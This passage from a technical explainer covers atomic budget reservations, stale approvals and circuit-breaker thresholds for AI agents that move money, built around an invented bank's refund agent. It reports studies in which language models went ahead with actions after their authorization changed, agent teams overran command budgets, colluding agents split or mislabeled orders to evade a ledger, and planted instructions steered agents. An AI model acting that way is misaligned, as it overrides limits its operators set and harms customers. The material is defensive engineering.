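| After confirming | 1,250 + 0 | 2,150 + 0 | 6,550 + 0 |
| After canceling instead | 1,200 + 0 | 2,100 + 0 | 6,500 + 0 |

If the workflow had only $30 left, the bank would refuse the refund even though it fit within the agent's limit and the bank-wide limit. The payment protocol *AESP* instead allows a payment if any matching policy permits it, and an agent may hold several policies, such as one for each vendor. That works when each policy is meant as a separate allowance, but it would defeat an overall ceiling, because a payment blocked by one exhausted budget could go through under another.

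The bank can reserve record edits and customers the same way it reserves money. A call that credits 5,000 accounts must reserve 5,000 record edits before it starts. The customer total needs an extra rule because two pending refunds to a customer not yet counted add only one customer. Canceling one refund must not remove that customer from the total while the other is still pending. Mohammadi and Bindschaedler allow for charges with several components, but they tested only money.

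The ledger also has to get the amount from the action itself. *TrustBound* (2026), a payment system for AI agents, reads the amount from the authenticated checkout and rejects a signed $200 checkout that arrives with a separate claim of $1. It also rejects negative amounts, because a reservation of −$50 would create $50 of extra room under the limit.

### Two refunds and $60 of room

Suppose the refund agent has spent $1,540 of its $1,600 hourly limit. Two copies of the agent are working in parallel, and both propose a $50 refund at the same moment. With an ordinary check, the following can happen:

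1. The check for refund A reads a total of $1,540. Adding $50 gives $1,590, so A passes.
2. The check for refund B also reads $1,540, because A hasn't been paid yet. B passes too.
3. The bank pays both, and the total reaches $1,640.

Both checks were arithmetically correct, but the total is now $40 over the limit. The excess grows with the number of simultaneous requests. If *n* requests for *c* dollars each all read the total while *r* dollars remain, and *r* is at least *c*, the excess is *nc* − *r*. A hundred such refunds made simultaneously would exceed the limit by $4,940.

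An atomic reservation prevents this because the ledger checks the remaining room and sets the money aside in one step that no other request can interrupt. Refund A reserves $50, leaving $10 of room. The ledger then refuses refund B because its $50 exceeds the remaining $10. If A later fails and the software cancels its reservation, B can be retried.

In a database, the check and the update can be a single instruction, such as "add 50 to the reserved amount if the total stays within 1,600". With several limits, the instructions must all belong to one transaction, which either completes in full or has no effect.

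In *Token Budgets*, Khan (2026) tested this race on agents' spending on calls to language models. When agents delegated work and shared a budget, checking the budget and spending from it in separate steps led to overspending in all 30 trials. Three correctly coordinated versions, including a simple counter with a lock, stayed within the limit in all 30 trials each. Khan also collected 63 confirmed budget overruns from public reports on agent software, and found this race in 11 cases in the wider catalog. Both the trials and the reports concern computing bills rather than customers' money, and a collection of complaints can't show how common the fault is.

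Showing agents their running total is a poor substitute for enforcing a limit on it. Heng (2026), in *Global Coherence*, gave a team of three agents a joint limit of 20 commands. The team exceeded the limit in all five trials, using about three times as many commands as allowed. When the agents could see a live count, they still exceeded it in four of five trials. When the surrounding software kept the count and refused the 21st command, the team never exceeded the limit, and its average progress on the task didn't fall. Five trials per condition is very few, but the software's refusal guaranteed that the team stayed within the limit.

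### When a correct check goes stale

The two refunds conflicted within a fraction of a second, but the same problem arises whenever time passes between a check and the action it permits. Peng and Wu (2026), in *Stateful Governance for Concurrent Agentic Systems*, call this stale authorization, meaning that a system acts on an approval after the facts behind it have changed. In their example, a team has spent 9 of its 10 daily credits when two agents each request a transfer of 1 credit. Because the transfers are from different accounts, ordinary database safeguards may not detect a conflict, even though the two transfers together bring the team's spending to 11 credits.

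Their remedy, a system called MasuGate, requires each policy rule to declare which totals it reads and each action to declare which totals it changes. It then coordinates only the actions that share a total. The outcome is meant to always match what would happen if the actions ran one at a time in some order, with each checked against the state just before it.

Peng and Wu tested a prototype of their system, MasuGate, on a PostgreSQL database by sending 256 transfers against a budget with room for 50. Uncoordinated checking let through 79 on average. Cedar, a widely used policy engine, let through 81 when the test program supplied it with the current total. MasuGate allowed exactly 50, as did one lock over the whole system and a hand-written database transaction. The experiment therefore supports coordinating the checks, but gives no reason to prefer MasuGate over the other two methods that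 kept to the limit. The advantage Peng and Wu claim for MasuGate is that staff can change the policy without rewriting the payment code.

Human approval can stretch the gap to hours. Suppose the agent prepares a $50 refund at 11:50 and an employee approves it at 14:00. Peng and Wu compared several ways to handle the wait:

- Rechecking the total after approval kept the budget safe, but in their tests a competing transfer always took the room first, so the system refused every transfer that a person had just approved.
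- Holding the budget closed during the wait preserved the approval, but a competing transfer had to wait about a second before the system refused it.
- Reserving the amount also preserved the approval, and the system refused the competitor immediately.

Reservations suit a refund queue best, but they make pending refunds count against the agent's limit. If 30 refunds of $50 are waiting for an employee's approval, they take up $1,500 of the $1,600 available to the agent. The bank therefore needs either a separate limit for refunds awaiting approval or a rule that cancels old requests.

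In a longer test, 256 scripted purchasing workflows competed for budgets and stock. Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit completed about 72 purchases on average, of which 59 were valid. Omnigent, another governance tool, completed about 108, of which 66 were valid. MasuGate completed about 71, all valid. Microsoft's tool reserved each agent's daily cost in one atomic step and never exceeded the daily limit. Its failures involved team budgets and stock levels, which it checked in advance but didn't protect from changes between the check and the purchase. Peng and Wu configured the rival tools themselves, used no language model and chose how often the workflows would collide, so the results are weak evidence of how often each tool would fail in a live deployment.

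Faults like this occur in real products. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects*, examined 17 security advisories for three deployed agent products, all describing flaws that have since been fixed. In five, an approval stayed in force after the facts it depended on had changed. In the other twelve, the approval didn't cover what the agent did. He also gave five language models a written authorization rule and changed their authority during the task. When nothing signaled the change, all five mostly went ahead with the unauthorized action, even when they could have looked the change up. The system that carries out the payment should therefore make the final check.

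MasuGate's guarantee covers only changes that pass through it. If an employee corrects balances with a script that writes directly to the database, the totals may be wrong from then on. MasuGate also can't make an outside payment network part of a database transaction, a problem Peng and Wu leave to future work.

### Payments with an unknown outcome

Suppose the bank reserves $50 against the running total and sends a refund to the payment system, but the connection drops before an answer arrives. The customer may already have the money. If the software cancels the reservation, the total may be $50 too low. If the agent simply tries again, the customer may get two refunds.

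*Agent libOS* (2026), an experimental operating layer for agents, releases a reservation only when it can confirm that the action never started. If the outcome is unclear and it has no better measurement, it counts the full reserved amount toward the total. This can overstate the total, but the bank can correct it later by comparing the reservation ledger with its accounting books. The reservation must be on durable storage before the payment begins, or a crash could erase the only record of the pending payment.

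*TrustBound* applies the same caution to allowances. If a task claims $300 of a $500 travel budget and then ends, the $300 stays reserved, because some of it may already be spent or in transit. An unclaimed allowance goes back into the budget. The prototype has no automatic way to recover the unspent part of a claimed allowance, so a bank that copied it would need another process to return that money to the budget.

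The bank gives each refund a unique number and reuses it on every retry, so the payment system can detect the repeat and return the earlier result instead of paying again. The reservation ledger uses the same number to avoid confirming one refund twice.

Abandoned reservations need an expiry date, or they slowly fill the limit. But letting a reservation expire is unsafe if the payment could still go through afterward. Santos-Grueiro's design prevents this by turning an approval into a single-use permit with an expiry date. The payment system uses up the permit in the same step as the action. Once the permit has expired, the payment can't start, so the bank can release the reservation.

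The cost of an action isn't always known in advance. A fee refund has a fixed amount, but the cost of a call to a language model depends on the length of the answer. Khan's default method reserved about six times the actual cost on average. A more accurate method reserved close to the actual cost but added one to two seconds per call. A bank making a bulk correction with an uncertain total would face the same choice. It could reserve the maximum and block other work, or take the time to calculate the total first.

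### A simulated purchasing fleet

*The Irreversibility Budget* has the fullest test of checking the running total before an action commits. It simulates 50 purchasing agents, each of which may place orders of up to $50,000, subject to its own rate limit. The company tolerates $250,000 of losses in a trading day, which the simulation divides into 1,000 time steps, or ticks. The median order is about $15,000, and the company recovers 75% of an order's value on average.

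For most of the day, each agent has a 0.05% chance of proposing an order in any tick, or about 25 orders a day for the whole fleet. Then a supplier's price alert reaches all the agents. The alert is a shared trigger, an event or input that makes many agents take the same kind of action at once. For 50 ticks, each agent's chance of proposing an order rises to 5%, which adds about 125 orders.

Mohammadi and Bindschaedler ran the simulation 300 times. With only the local checks, the fleet exceeded the tolerance in every run and ended at 2.4 times the tolerance on average. A rough calculation gives nearly the same answer, since losing 25% of each of about 150 orders of $15,000 comes to $562,500, or 2.25 times the tolerance.

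In the other version, a shared ledger reserved 52% of each order's value, which was the previous section's cautious estimate of loss. It refused any order that would take the total reserved past the $250,000 tolerance. None of the 300 runs exceeded the tolerance. The average loss was only 48% of it, because the ledger reserved 52 cents for every dollar ordered while the company lost 25 cents.

The gap between local checks and the ledger widened with more agents. Local checks were safe with ten agents, but losses reached 9.7 times the tolerance with 200 and 48 times with 1,000. The ledger kept losses near 48% of the tolerance at every size. The 48-times figure depends on the tolerance staying at $250,000 while the fleet grows twentyfold, and a company with 1,000 purchasing agents would probably accept a larger loss. Still, each agent a company adds with the same approved limits raises its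 possible loss, and nobody may think to revisit the total.

The simulation also included a circuit breaker that stopped all the agents once the losses it had observed reached the tolerance. With instant data, losses ended at 1.03 times the tolerance. With data 50 ticks old, they ended at 2.2 times, almost as high as with local checks alone. The delay was as long as the burst, so most of the purchases had already gone through when the breaker tripped. The breaker had no safety margin because its trip level equaled the tolerance. A lower trip level would leave some room for overshoot, but no reasonable margin can make up for data that arrives after the burst is over.

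Reservations let a breaker that reads spent plus reserved amounts count each refund before the money leaves. The ledger can also keep the total within a hard limit while the breaker reduces the agent's authority and calls in a person.

Splitting orders into small pieces did little to get around the ledger. In one test, colluding agents tried to move $1.5 million in amounts below the per-order cap. The local checks passed all of it, and losses reached 3.9 times the tolerance. The ledger let through $459,000 however finely the attackers split the total, because it counts two $10,000 orders the same as one $20,000 order. Limiting each agent to 5% of the budget cut this to $200,000, even with 40 colluding agents.

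An attacker who can't steal more than the limit can still stop honest agents from working by using up the shared budget. At the standard 52% charge, the $459,000 would use about $239,000 of the $250,000 budget, leaving almost nothing for the other agents.

### Budget size and the work it blocks

A hard limit inevitably blocks some legitimate work. In the simulation, a budget equal to the tolerance let through all routine orders before the burst but only 14% of the orders in it. Half that budget still let through 93% of routine orders. The limit mostly blocked orders in the burst, as intended, but the price alert had made buying rational for each agent, so some of the blocked orders may have been good ones.

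Doubling the budget let more of the burst through but pushed losses over the tolerance in 33% of runs. Losses from a full $250,000 budget had averaged 48% of the tolerance, so losses from a full $500,000 budget should average about 96%, and ordinary variation will take many runs past 100%.

Agents with routine orders after the burst suffered most, because the burst had used up the budget and they had to wait until the next window. The invented bank would have the same problem if a fault at 10:00 used up the whole daily refund limit. Even if staff fixed the policy at 10:30, customers with valid claims would have to wait until the following day.

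Mohammadi and Bindschaedler tested a workaround called re-authorization, in which a separate authority could approve up to 50 extra orders per window, charged to a separate account instead of the main budget. This restored 93% of the work after the burst and added $75,000 of recorded exposure. Their definition of an overrun excludes losses that an authority has approved, so the budget's record of no overruns doesn't account for this $75,000. A bank should include approved losses when it compares its total losses with its tolerance.

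Replenishing the budget more often would also let more routine work through, but it would expose the bank to the slow campaigns described in the previous section.

### When the ledger charges the wrong amount

All these results assume that the ledger charges enough for each order. When Mohammadi and Bindschaedler halved the charges, losses exceeded the tolerance in 32% of runs, almost the same as when they doubled the budget, since either error lets through twice as many orders. When they charged four times too much, only 5% of the proposed value went through. They prefer overcharging because staff soon notice when work stops, whereas an undercharge leaves no trace in the ledger.

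The results were worse when colluding agents could mislabel final transfers as refundable. The amount they moved rose to $1 million, and losses exceeded the tolerance in 77% of runs. The proposed defense is a registry, outside the agents' control, that identifies each action from the tool and the request it sends. Any action the registry can't identify gets the highest charge that could apply. The invented bank would similarly classify a payment by its destination rather than the agent's description.

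A shared trigger can make even a charge estimated in good faith too low. In another test, the price alert also cut the recoverable share from 75% to 25%. A $100 order lost $75 on average, but the ledger still charged $52 for it. Losses exceeded the tolerance in 59% of runs, although every ledger total was within the limit.

Raising the charge when the burst started solved the problem only if detection was almost instant. With a five-tick delay, 39% of runs still went over budget, and a ten-tick delay was no better than having no detector. The fleet proposes about 25 orders in ten ticks, which would use $195,000 of the budget at the median price, so there was probably little left to protect. A bank may therefore do better to use the higher charge from the start for actions that many agents could take together.

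The simulation assumes that agents respond alike to the same event. Mohammadi and Bindschaedler tested this assumption on 38,452 recorded runs from two public benchmarks, τ-bench and AgentDojo. About 22% of the agents' tool calls changed something outside the agent, such as making a payment or deleting a file. In τ-bench, the type of change depended far more on the task than on the run. In AgentDojo, researchers plant a malicious instruction in material that agents read while doing different tasks. A given instruction produced the same external action in 84% of runs on average, and the least effective instruction did so in 48%.

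They conclude that the situation their budget targets is "the common case". The traces support only the narrower claim that agents given the same task or the same planted instruction often take the same action, as expected of software built on similar models. The benchmarks don't show how often an event affects all of a bank's agents at once, how much money moves as a result, or how much of it the bank recovers.

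The study has other limits, most of which Mohammadi and Bindschaedler acknowledge. They tested a simulator rather than a deployed system, and it didn't run the full cycle of reserving, confirming and canceling. Canceled orders returned nothing to the budget, so the simulation probably overstates how much work the budget blocks. It probably also understates the risk, because they constructed the charges from known distributions. The ledger guarantees that declared charges stay within the budget, but whether real losses stay within the tolerance depends on the quality of those charges.

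### When the ledger is unreachable

The refund agent will eventually try to reserve $50 and get no response, so the bank has to decide in advance what happens in that case.

During a half-hour outage, a faulty agent could issue $72,000 of refunds if the bank skips the check and keeps paying. If the bank stops refunds instead, about 20 ordinary customers wait up to half an hour. Stopping is the better default for money leaving the bank. The faulty agent may also have caused the outage by flooding the ledger with requests. Knight's risk monitor gave inaccurate reports on the morning of the firm's trading failure because the volume of trades had overloaded it.

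Servers that keep separate counts and reconcile them later can together exceed the limit. Mohammadi and Bindschaedler call a budget tracked this way advisory, and write that "a budget that can be double-spent provides telemetry rather than control". If four disconnected servers each count $1,600 remaining, they could spend $6,400 in total.

Fixed shares avoid that. Under the Federal Register release, a broker with a $1 million limit for a customer and access to five exchanges may allow $200,000 at each. The broker may not raise one exchange's share because another's is unused, since the controls are separate and the unused share could still be used later. If the bank divides its agent's $1,600 limit equally among four servers, each can pay up to $400 without contacting the ledger, and together they can't exceed $1,600.

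The drawback is that a server that receives most of the complaints stops at $400 even when the others have money left. The ledger can move unused shares between servers while it is available, but during an outage it must treat the full share of any server it can't reach as spent. Each server also needs a durable record of what it has paid, or it could spend its $400 again after a restart.

The bank can apply different rules to different actions. Balance lookups can continue within their own limit, and fee credits can draw on the server's share because they are easy to reverse. External transfers should wait until the ledger is available again. In the meantime, the agent can prepare the waiting refunds so that an employee or the restored system can process them quickly.

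### The cost in delay and availability

The arithmetic takes almost no time. In Mohammadi and Bindschaedler's benchmark, reserving and confirming across three levels took a median of 2.6 microseconds, but the ledger ran in one machine's memory and wasn't saved to disk or copied elsewhere. A ledger that has to survive a crash must write every reservation to durable storage, and one spread over several machines must also send messages between them.

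Peng and Wu's database prototype gives a more realistic idea of the delay. With 32 clients sending transfers, it completed about 89 a second. If all the clients were constantly busy, each transfer took roughly a third of a second, much of it overhead from the prototype's software. The invented agent makes only 40 refunds an hour, so its customers wouldn't notice the delay.

A large fleet has a different problem, because every action in the bank must update the same institution-wide total. If each payment keeps that total locked while it runs, payments can only run one at a time. Peng and Wu tested this with 10 milliseconds of work done while holding the lock. Their system handled about 53 transfers a second with one lock for the whole system and about 86 with separate locks for 16 budgets. With no work done while holding the lock, the single lock was slightly faster because it needed less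 bookkeeping. The bank should therefore lock the total only while it writes the reservation, and release it before making the payment.

For a small operation, ledger downtime is a bigger problem than ledger delay. A ledger that is up 99.9% of the time would be down for about 3.7 of the agent's 3,650 working hours a year. If refunds stop during those hours, about 146 customers a year will have to wait. A standby copy reduces that number, but it must have every reservation before it takes over. If it is missing reservations from the last few seconds, the agent could use the same part of the remaining limit twice.

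## Setting thresholds and choosing what trips the breaker

A trip level has to be low enough to stop a fault before it exceeds the bank's tolerance, yet high enough that ordinary business rarely reaches it. Sometimes no level meets both conditions, and the bank has to slow the agent down or get its data sooner before any limit on the total can help.

### From tolerance to trip level

The agent keeps working until the restriction takes effect, so the overshoot can be as large as

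overshoot = *R* × *V* × *D*

where *R* is the highest rate at which the agent can act, *V* is the largest value of one action, and *D* is the delay between an action and the restriction that follows from it. The breaker must therefore act while the tolerance still has room for the overshoot:

trip level = tolerance − overshoot

Suppose the invented bank sets a tolerance of $15,000 a day for its refund agent. The breaker takes the day's total from the accounting system, which is five minutes behind. The faulty agent makes two refunds a second of up to $50 each, so in those five minutes it can make 600 refunds worth up to $30,000. The formula therefore gives a trip level of minus $15,000. No trip level can keep losses within the tolerance, because even a breaker that tripped on the first wrong refund could let through twice that amount.

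Using the average refund of $20 instead of the maximum gives an overshoot of $12,000 and a trip level of $3,000, but the agent passes $3,000 in under four hours on an ordinary day. The average is also unreliable during a fault, because a bad policy edit can change the size of refunds as well as their number.

The bank has to reduce one of the three factors. Getting the totals within 30 seconds would cut the overshoot to $3,000, but may mean rebuilding the feed from the accounting system. Capping the agent at 12 refunds a minute is much easier and has the same effect, since 12 × 5 × $50 is also $3,000. The trip level is then $12,000 a day, compared with ordinary refunds of $8,000. The cap is 18 times the agent's normal average pace, so customers would hardly notice it. The payment system has to enforce the cap itself, for example with a token bucket, because a cap based on the late totals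 would also be five minutes late.

For money, the reservation ledger in the previous section removes most of this delay. The formula still matters for a bank without such a ledger, and for anything the bank learns only afterward, such as complaints.

The bank should use the longest delay it expects in the formula, rather than the average. High volume can delay the data, as it did at Knight Capital, and that is when a breaker is most likely to be needed. If a burst of refunds increased the delay in the invented bank's totals to ten minutes, the overshoot would double to $6,000 and refunds could reach $18,000. The breaker should therefore also trip when its latest total is more than five minutes old.

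An action already under way also adds to the overshoot. *GateTruth* (2026), a study of benchmarks for AI chip design, checks each agent's budget only before and after a call, so a single long call can exceed the budget before the next check. A bulk correction of 5,000 accounts could exceed the bank's limit in the same way. The bank can either include the full value of its largest bulk job in its overshoot estimate or split such jobs into small batches and check between them.

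The $12,000 includes every refund, even legitimate ones, because the breaker can't distinguish them from wrong ones. This is cautious, since wrong refunds can't add up to more than the total. A bank that counts estimated losses instead of face value doesn't have that protection.

### Adding an hourly level

A daily level is slow to react when a fault starts early in the day. If nothing has been refunded yet, an agent issuing $20 refunds at the capped rate pays out $240 a minute and takes 50 minutes to reach $12,000. The breaker detects this five minutes later, when refunds total $13,200.

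An hourly trip level of $2,000, two and a half times the ordinary $800, shortens this considerably. The agent reaches it in about eight minutes, and the restriction takes effect after about 13 minutes and $3,200 in refunds. If every refund were $50, the agent would reach $2,000 sooner, and refunds would total $5,000 by the time the restriction took effect.

The bank still needs the daily level, because an agent that refunds $1,900 an hour never trips the hourly one but would pass the daily level of $12,000 after a little over six hours. An even slower fault can escape both. The ten extra refunds an hour described earlier bring the daily total to only $10,000. Over 30 days, ordinary refunds come to $240,000, with a standard deviation of at most about $3,500 if refunds arrive independently. A 30-day level of $260,000 would leave plenty of room for that variation and would trip after about ten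 days of the slow fault, which would have cost $20,000 by then.

### A limit on reach

The bank can use the same subtraction to set a limit on the number of customers, but the tolerance depends on how many accounts it can correct. At six minutes per customer, ten employees working an eight-hour day can correct 800 accounts. If the bank wants to finish any cleanup within a day, its tolerance is 800 customers.

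At 12 single-customer refunds a minute, the agent can reach 60 more customers during the five-minute delay. The trip level is therefore 740 customers a day, while the agent ordinarily reaches 400. If a fault makes the agent credit $1 to each customer, this limit trips after about an hour, when the agent has credited only $740.

The calculation depends on how many customers one action can affect. If one call can credit 50 accounts and the cap counts calls, the overshoot is 3,000 customers and no trip level works. The cap has to count accounts, or the bank has to give the agent bulk tools only for planned work.

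### How often ordinary business would trip it

On an ordinary day, about 20 customers wait for their refunds if the bank takes half an hour to review a false trip. Employees also learn to dismiss the alert if false trips are frequent. Before setting a threshold, the bank should estimate how often normal traffic would reach it.

The simplest estimate assumes that refunds arrive independently at a steady average rate, λ. The count in an hour then follows a Poisson distribution, in which the probability of exactly *n* refunds is

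*P*(*n*) = e^−λ × λ^*n* / *n*!

For an average of 40 an hour, the standard deviation is the square root of 40, or about 6.3. The chance that an ordinary hour reaches a proposed level is the sum of the probabilities of all counts at or above that level. The agent works 3,650 hours a year, so a chance of 0.19% means about seven false trips a year.

But refunds aren't independent when the bank gives many customers a reason to complain on the same morning. Suppose it posts account fees on one day each month, and the agent then makes 100 refunds an hour for three hours instead of its usual 40. These surges occupy only 36 hours a year, but they change the estimates completely.

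| Trip level, refunds an hour | False trips a year if every hour averages 40 | False trips a year with fee days |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 7 | 43 |
| 80 | almost none | 35 |
| 100 | almost none | 18 |
| 130 | almost none | 0.1 |

The hourly level of $2,000 equals 100 refunds of $20. If refunds arrived at a steady rate, it would almost never trip by accident. With fee days included, it would trip on ten or eleven of the twelve. The table counts separate clock hours. A sliding window would trip somewhat more often because it gives the total more chances to cross the level.

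The bank can easily check for bunching by comparing the variance of the hourly counts with their mean, since the two are equal in a Poisson distribution. With fee days, the counts over a year would have a mean of about 41 but a variance of about 76, so the bank should not trust the Poisson estimate. It can instead run each proposed level against a year of past refunds and count how often the breaker would have tripped. This needs no formula, but a year contains only twelve fee days and one holiday season, so the bank still needs some judgment about rare events.

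The invented bank could fix this by raising the hourly level to $2,600 on fee days. Even if refunds vary in size, it would then have roughly one false trip a year at most. In a real fault at the capped rate, the breaker would trip two and a half minutes later, after another $600 in refunds.

The daily trip level is harder to raise because the tolerance limits it. Refunds on a fee day average $11,600, close enough to the $12,000 trip level that the breaker would trip on perhaps three fee days a year. Halving the cap to six refunds a minute reduces the overshoot to $1,500, so the trip level can rise to $13,500 without changing the tolerance. Six a minute is still more than three times the average pace in the busy hours.

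A bank can also go wrong by setting a limit just above the highest value it has seen. *Bounded Loops* (2026) describes this problem with time limits for software that runs agents. A limit based on the slowest step on record would never have taken effect, because another limit would have stopped the run first. The maximum also rose from 178 to 271 seconds between two sets of measurements, while the 75th percentile was 72.5 seconds both times. The paper therefore used the 75th percentile, rounded up to 90 seconds. A bank needs a higher percentile for a breaker, since one day in four exceeds the 75th, but the highest percentiles depend on only a few days of data.

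### Different levels for different customers and agents

A single threshold rarely suits every agent. *Agentic Commerce Bench* (2026), a test of fraud detection for agents that spend money, sets each simulated agent's limit at 2.5 to 12 times its typical spending, so a five-cent payment can exceed one agent's limit and be unremarkable for another.

Relative limits still produce errors when normal and harmful behavior overlap. In the benchmark, 4.8% of honest purchases cost more than 1.45 times the quoted price, while overcharges range from 1.15 to 1.70 times. A threshold of 1.45 would flag those honest purchases and would miss more than half of the overcharges if they were spread evenly over their range. The overlap is deliberate, because if there were a gap between honest purchases and overcharges, a threshold set in that gap would score perfectly and the benchmark would test nothing.

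Banks on FedNow, the Federal Reserve's instant-payment network, can set thresholds for the value and speed of payments by customer segment, according to Federal Reserve Financial Services' *FedNow Service launches new risk mitigation features and $1 million transaction limit*. The announcement gives the example of a higher cumulative threshold for business customers and a lower one for new account holders, but reports no results.

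FedNow introduced the feature when it raised the largest permitted payment from $500,000 to $1 million. A breaker that uses delayed totals would have to allow for the increase. If a bank uses the new maximum, *V* doubles, and so does the overshoot unless the bank also lowers the rate or the delay.

### Planned bulk work

Some legitimate jobs will exceed any sensible limit. Suppose the bank mistakenly charged 3,000 customers a $10 fee and wants the agent to refund it. The refunds would total $30,000 and affect 3,000 customers, far above the daily trip levels of $12,000 and 740 customers.

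Raising the daily level to $42,000 would let the job through but also let the agent spend the extra $30,000 on anything else. If nobody lowered it again, a fault the next morning could run at the capped rate for almost three hours, instead of 50 minutes, before tripping the breaker.

A separate allowance avoids this. An employee approves a fixed list of 3,000 accounts, a credit of exactly $10 for each, and a period from 18:00 to 23:00 on one date. At 12 accounts a minute, the work takes four hours and ten minutes. The payment system counts a credit against the allowance only if the account and amount match the list, and only once per account. Any other refund still counts toward the ordinary limits. The allowance expires at 23:00, whether or not the agent has finished.

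The re-authorization scheme in *The Irreversibility Budget* also keeps approved extra orders in a separate account, so that the records distinguish risk someone chose to take from risk the ledger failed to stop.

The allowance limits the job to what the employee approved, but the approved list may be wrong, so the agent could process the first 50 accounts and wait for a person to check them. The job also needs a way to stop partway. If complaints revealed an error and the bank took five minutes to act, another 60 customers would receive $10 each.

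### What can trip the breaker

A ceiling on the total is the most dependable trigger, but often not the earliest. The table compares it with four other triggers in a scenario where a policy edit causes the refund agent to approve nearly every request and work at its cap of 12 refunds a minute. The times exclude any delay in the data.

| Trigger | Time to reach it | Typical false trip |
|---|---|---|
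| A ceiling crossed | 8 minutes hourly, 50 daily | A busy but legitimate day |
| A jump in rate | 75 seconds | Fees post, or a queue clears after an outage |
| An unusual mix of actions | About 2 minutes | Many customers have the same valid complaint |
| Reversals and complaints | Days, or never | An unrelated service problem |
| The same change across several agents | Up to an hour | A shared but legitimate event |

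**A jump in rate** can trip the breaker. The agent normally makes about three refunds in five minutes. A trigger set at 15 in five minutes would trip by accident about once in ten years if refunds arrived at a steady rate, but about ten times a year once fee days are included. This trigger gives the bank the most warning, but it doesn't check whether the refunds are correct.

The trigger also needs a baseline for normal activity, and a baseline that updates itself can hide the fault. *Autonomous Topology Mutation* (2026) describes a system that splits an overloaded agent's tools between two new agents. An early version set its overload threshold at the 95th percentile of all load values so far. Under sustained overload, the threshold rose with the load, so the trigger never fired. The fix was to set the threshold from the first 20 measurements and then freeze it.

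A frozen baseline becomes outdated as the business grows, and it will be too high if the bank sets it on a fee day. The bank could update it monthly, using data from weeks that a person has checked. The repaired system also waits for three consecutive high readings before it acts. This filters out brief spikes, but at one reading a minute it would add two minutes to the overshoot calculation.

A breaker can trip on an unusual mix of actions. Suppose the refund agent normally approves 60% of requests. Ordinary traffic would then produce a run of 25 approvals about once every three or four years. At the capped rate, the faulty agent makes 25 approvals in about two minutes.

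This trigger works even when the faulty agent doesn't speed up. If the agent received its usual 67 requests an hour and approved them all, it would refund about $1,333 an hour, too little to reach the hourly level. It would take nine hours to reach the daily level, but only about 22 minutes to reach 25 approvals in a row.

But the false-trip rate depends heavily on the assumed approval rate. If the agent normally approved 80% of requests, the same trigger would trip falsely more than a hundred times a year. *AgentCity* (2026), which proposes a system for governing economies of agents, includes an alert with the same problem. The alert goes off when an adjudicator approves 20 cases in a row. The paper gives a 3.9% chance of a false alert if adjudicators normally approve 85% of cases, and more than 10% if they approve over 90%. These figures cover only one run of 20 decisions, so an adjudicator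 who makes many more in a month would set off more false alerts.

**Reversals and complaints** are the only triggers here that reflect whether the agent's actions were wrong. They are useful for wrongful debits, refused refunds and bad address changes, where customers have a reason to call. They may not help at all in the faulty hour, because few people complain about receiving $20. Employees may find and reverse the errors days later, after the agent has finished. The bank should count reversals from its own cleanup separately, as with the money total.

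To detect a change that affects several agents at once, the bank can count how many are above their usual range in the same hour, as well as keeping a combined total for each model version. If ten agents vary independently and each exceeds its own 90th percentile in one hour out of ten, seven or more will do so together only about once in 30 years. But fee days raise refunds for all the agents at once, so the bank has to compare a fee day with earlier fee days, not with an average day.

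*Distributional AGI Safety* (2025) proposes breakers for markets where many agents trade with each other. Its suggested triggers include a rapid rise in transaction frequency and one group of agents taking an unusual share of resources. It gives no numerical thresholds.

Requiring two triggers to agree reduces false trips, but often by less than multiplying their error rates would imply. *AgentCity* freezes an adjudicator only after two alerts, and multiplies 3.9% by itself to get a 0.15% chance of a false freeze. This assumes the alerts are independent, but at the invented bank, the rate trigger, the hourly ceiling and the comparison across agents could all trip on the same fee day for the same reason. The money and reach ceilings should therefore trip the breaker on their own, and the bank can use less certain triggers to start a milder restriction or a review.

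### Three or four standard deviations

Many triggers trip the breaker when a measure is *k* standard deviations from normal. A higher *k* gives fewer false trips but slower detection. Aldridge and Krawciw measured this tradeoff in a simulation of a fraud model that approves or declines transactions in batches of 1,000.

After batch 300, the simulated model started to rely on a feature that was unrelated to fraud but was a proxy for a protected characteristic, such as ethnicity. The false decline rate rose from 11% to 25% for customers with the feature and fell to 5% for everyone else. The overall decline rate stayed the same. In the main run, neither that rate nor fraud losses triggered an alarm in the next 200 batches.

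The monitor that did detect the change divides the cost of the model's wrong decisions by how far its predictions were from the actual outcomes. This ratio is high when the errors are near misses and falls when the model is confidently wrong. It fell only from 0.769 to 0.745, so the choice of *k* mattered a lot. The table gives results from 30 simulated runs at each setting.

| Trigger, standard deviations | Mean batches to detect | Runs with no detection | False-alarm rate |
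|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 18 | 0% | 0.4% |
| 4 | 35 | 0% | 0% |
| 5 | 83, when detected | 20% | 0% |

Raising the threshold from three to four standard deviations nearly doubled the detection delay. In the simulation, the extra 17 batches would mean about 700 more wrongly declined transactions in the affected group. When the change in the model was weaker, the monitor detected it in 83% of runs at three standard deviations but only 43% at four.

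The same step added much less delay in a simulated trading system, where the main monitor's average delay rose from 4.3 periods to 5.5. The change it had to detect was easier to distinguish from noise there. Aldridge and Krawciw choose a threshold of three for fraud, where a missed change may break fair-lending law, and four for trading, where they assume a false alarm leads only to a costly review. A bank would need to test either threshold on its own data before using it.

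Both systems are synthetic and change suddenly, so the results are weak evidence about gradual drift. The fraud monitor also requires labels showing which transactions were fraudulent, and these may take weeks to arrive through payment disputes. The 18 batches don't include this wait. A monitor like this can supplement a ceiling on the total but is too slow to replace one.

### Who sets and changes the limits

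In their answers on Rule 15c3-5, SEC staff say that a broker must use reasonable business judgment when setting a credit or capital threshold. The broker should be prepared to show why it chose that threshold, how the threshold meaningfully limits exposure, and how it monitors whether the threshold is still appropriate. Someone will eventually ask why the trip level for fee refunds is $12,000, and a good answer would cover the same three points.

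The hypothetical bank can answer with the calculation above. Its record would list the $15,000 tolerance and who approved it, the cap of 12 a minute, the measured five-minute delay, the estimate of false trips and the date of the next review. The bank should redo the calculation if it adds a new data feed or raises the refund limit, since either changes the result.

In *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps*, Bilal, Crowcroft and colleagues (2026) survey agents that help run computer networks and IT systems. They propose a contract for each level of autonomy that lists the agent's tools, budgets, checks and audit duties together. This would help a bank notice when it gives an agent a new tool without changing the agent's limits. They caution that describing such duties in a document doesn't enforce them.

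Brokers often fail to set sound thresholds even under a binding rule. FINRA, the industry body that oversees US brokers, reports findings from its examinations in *Market Access Controls*. One firm set buying power at hundreds of millions of dollars each for individual trader IDs at an affiliate, and several billion combined, with no data to support the figures. Another set an order-size control at 500% of a security's average daily trading volume, which FINRA called unreasonable.

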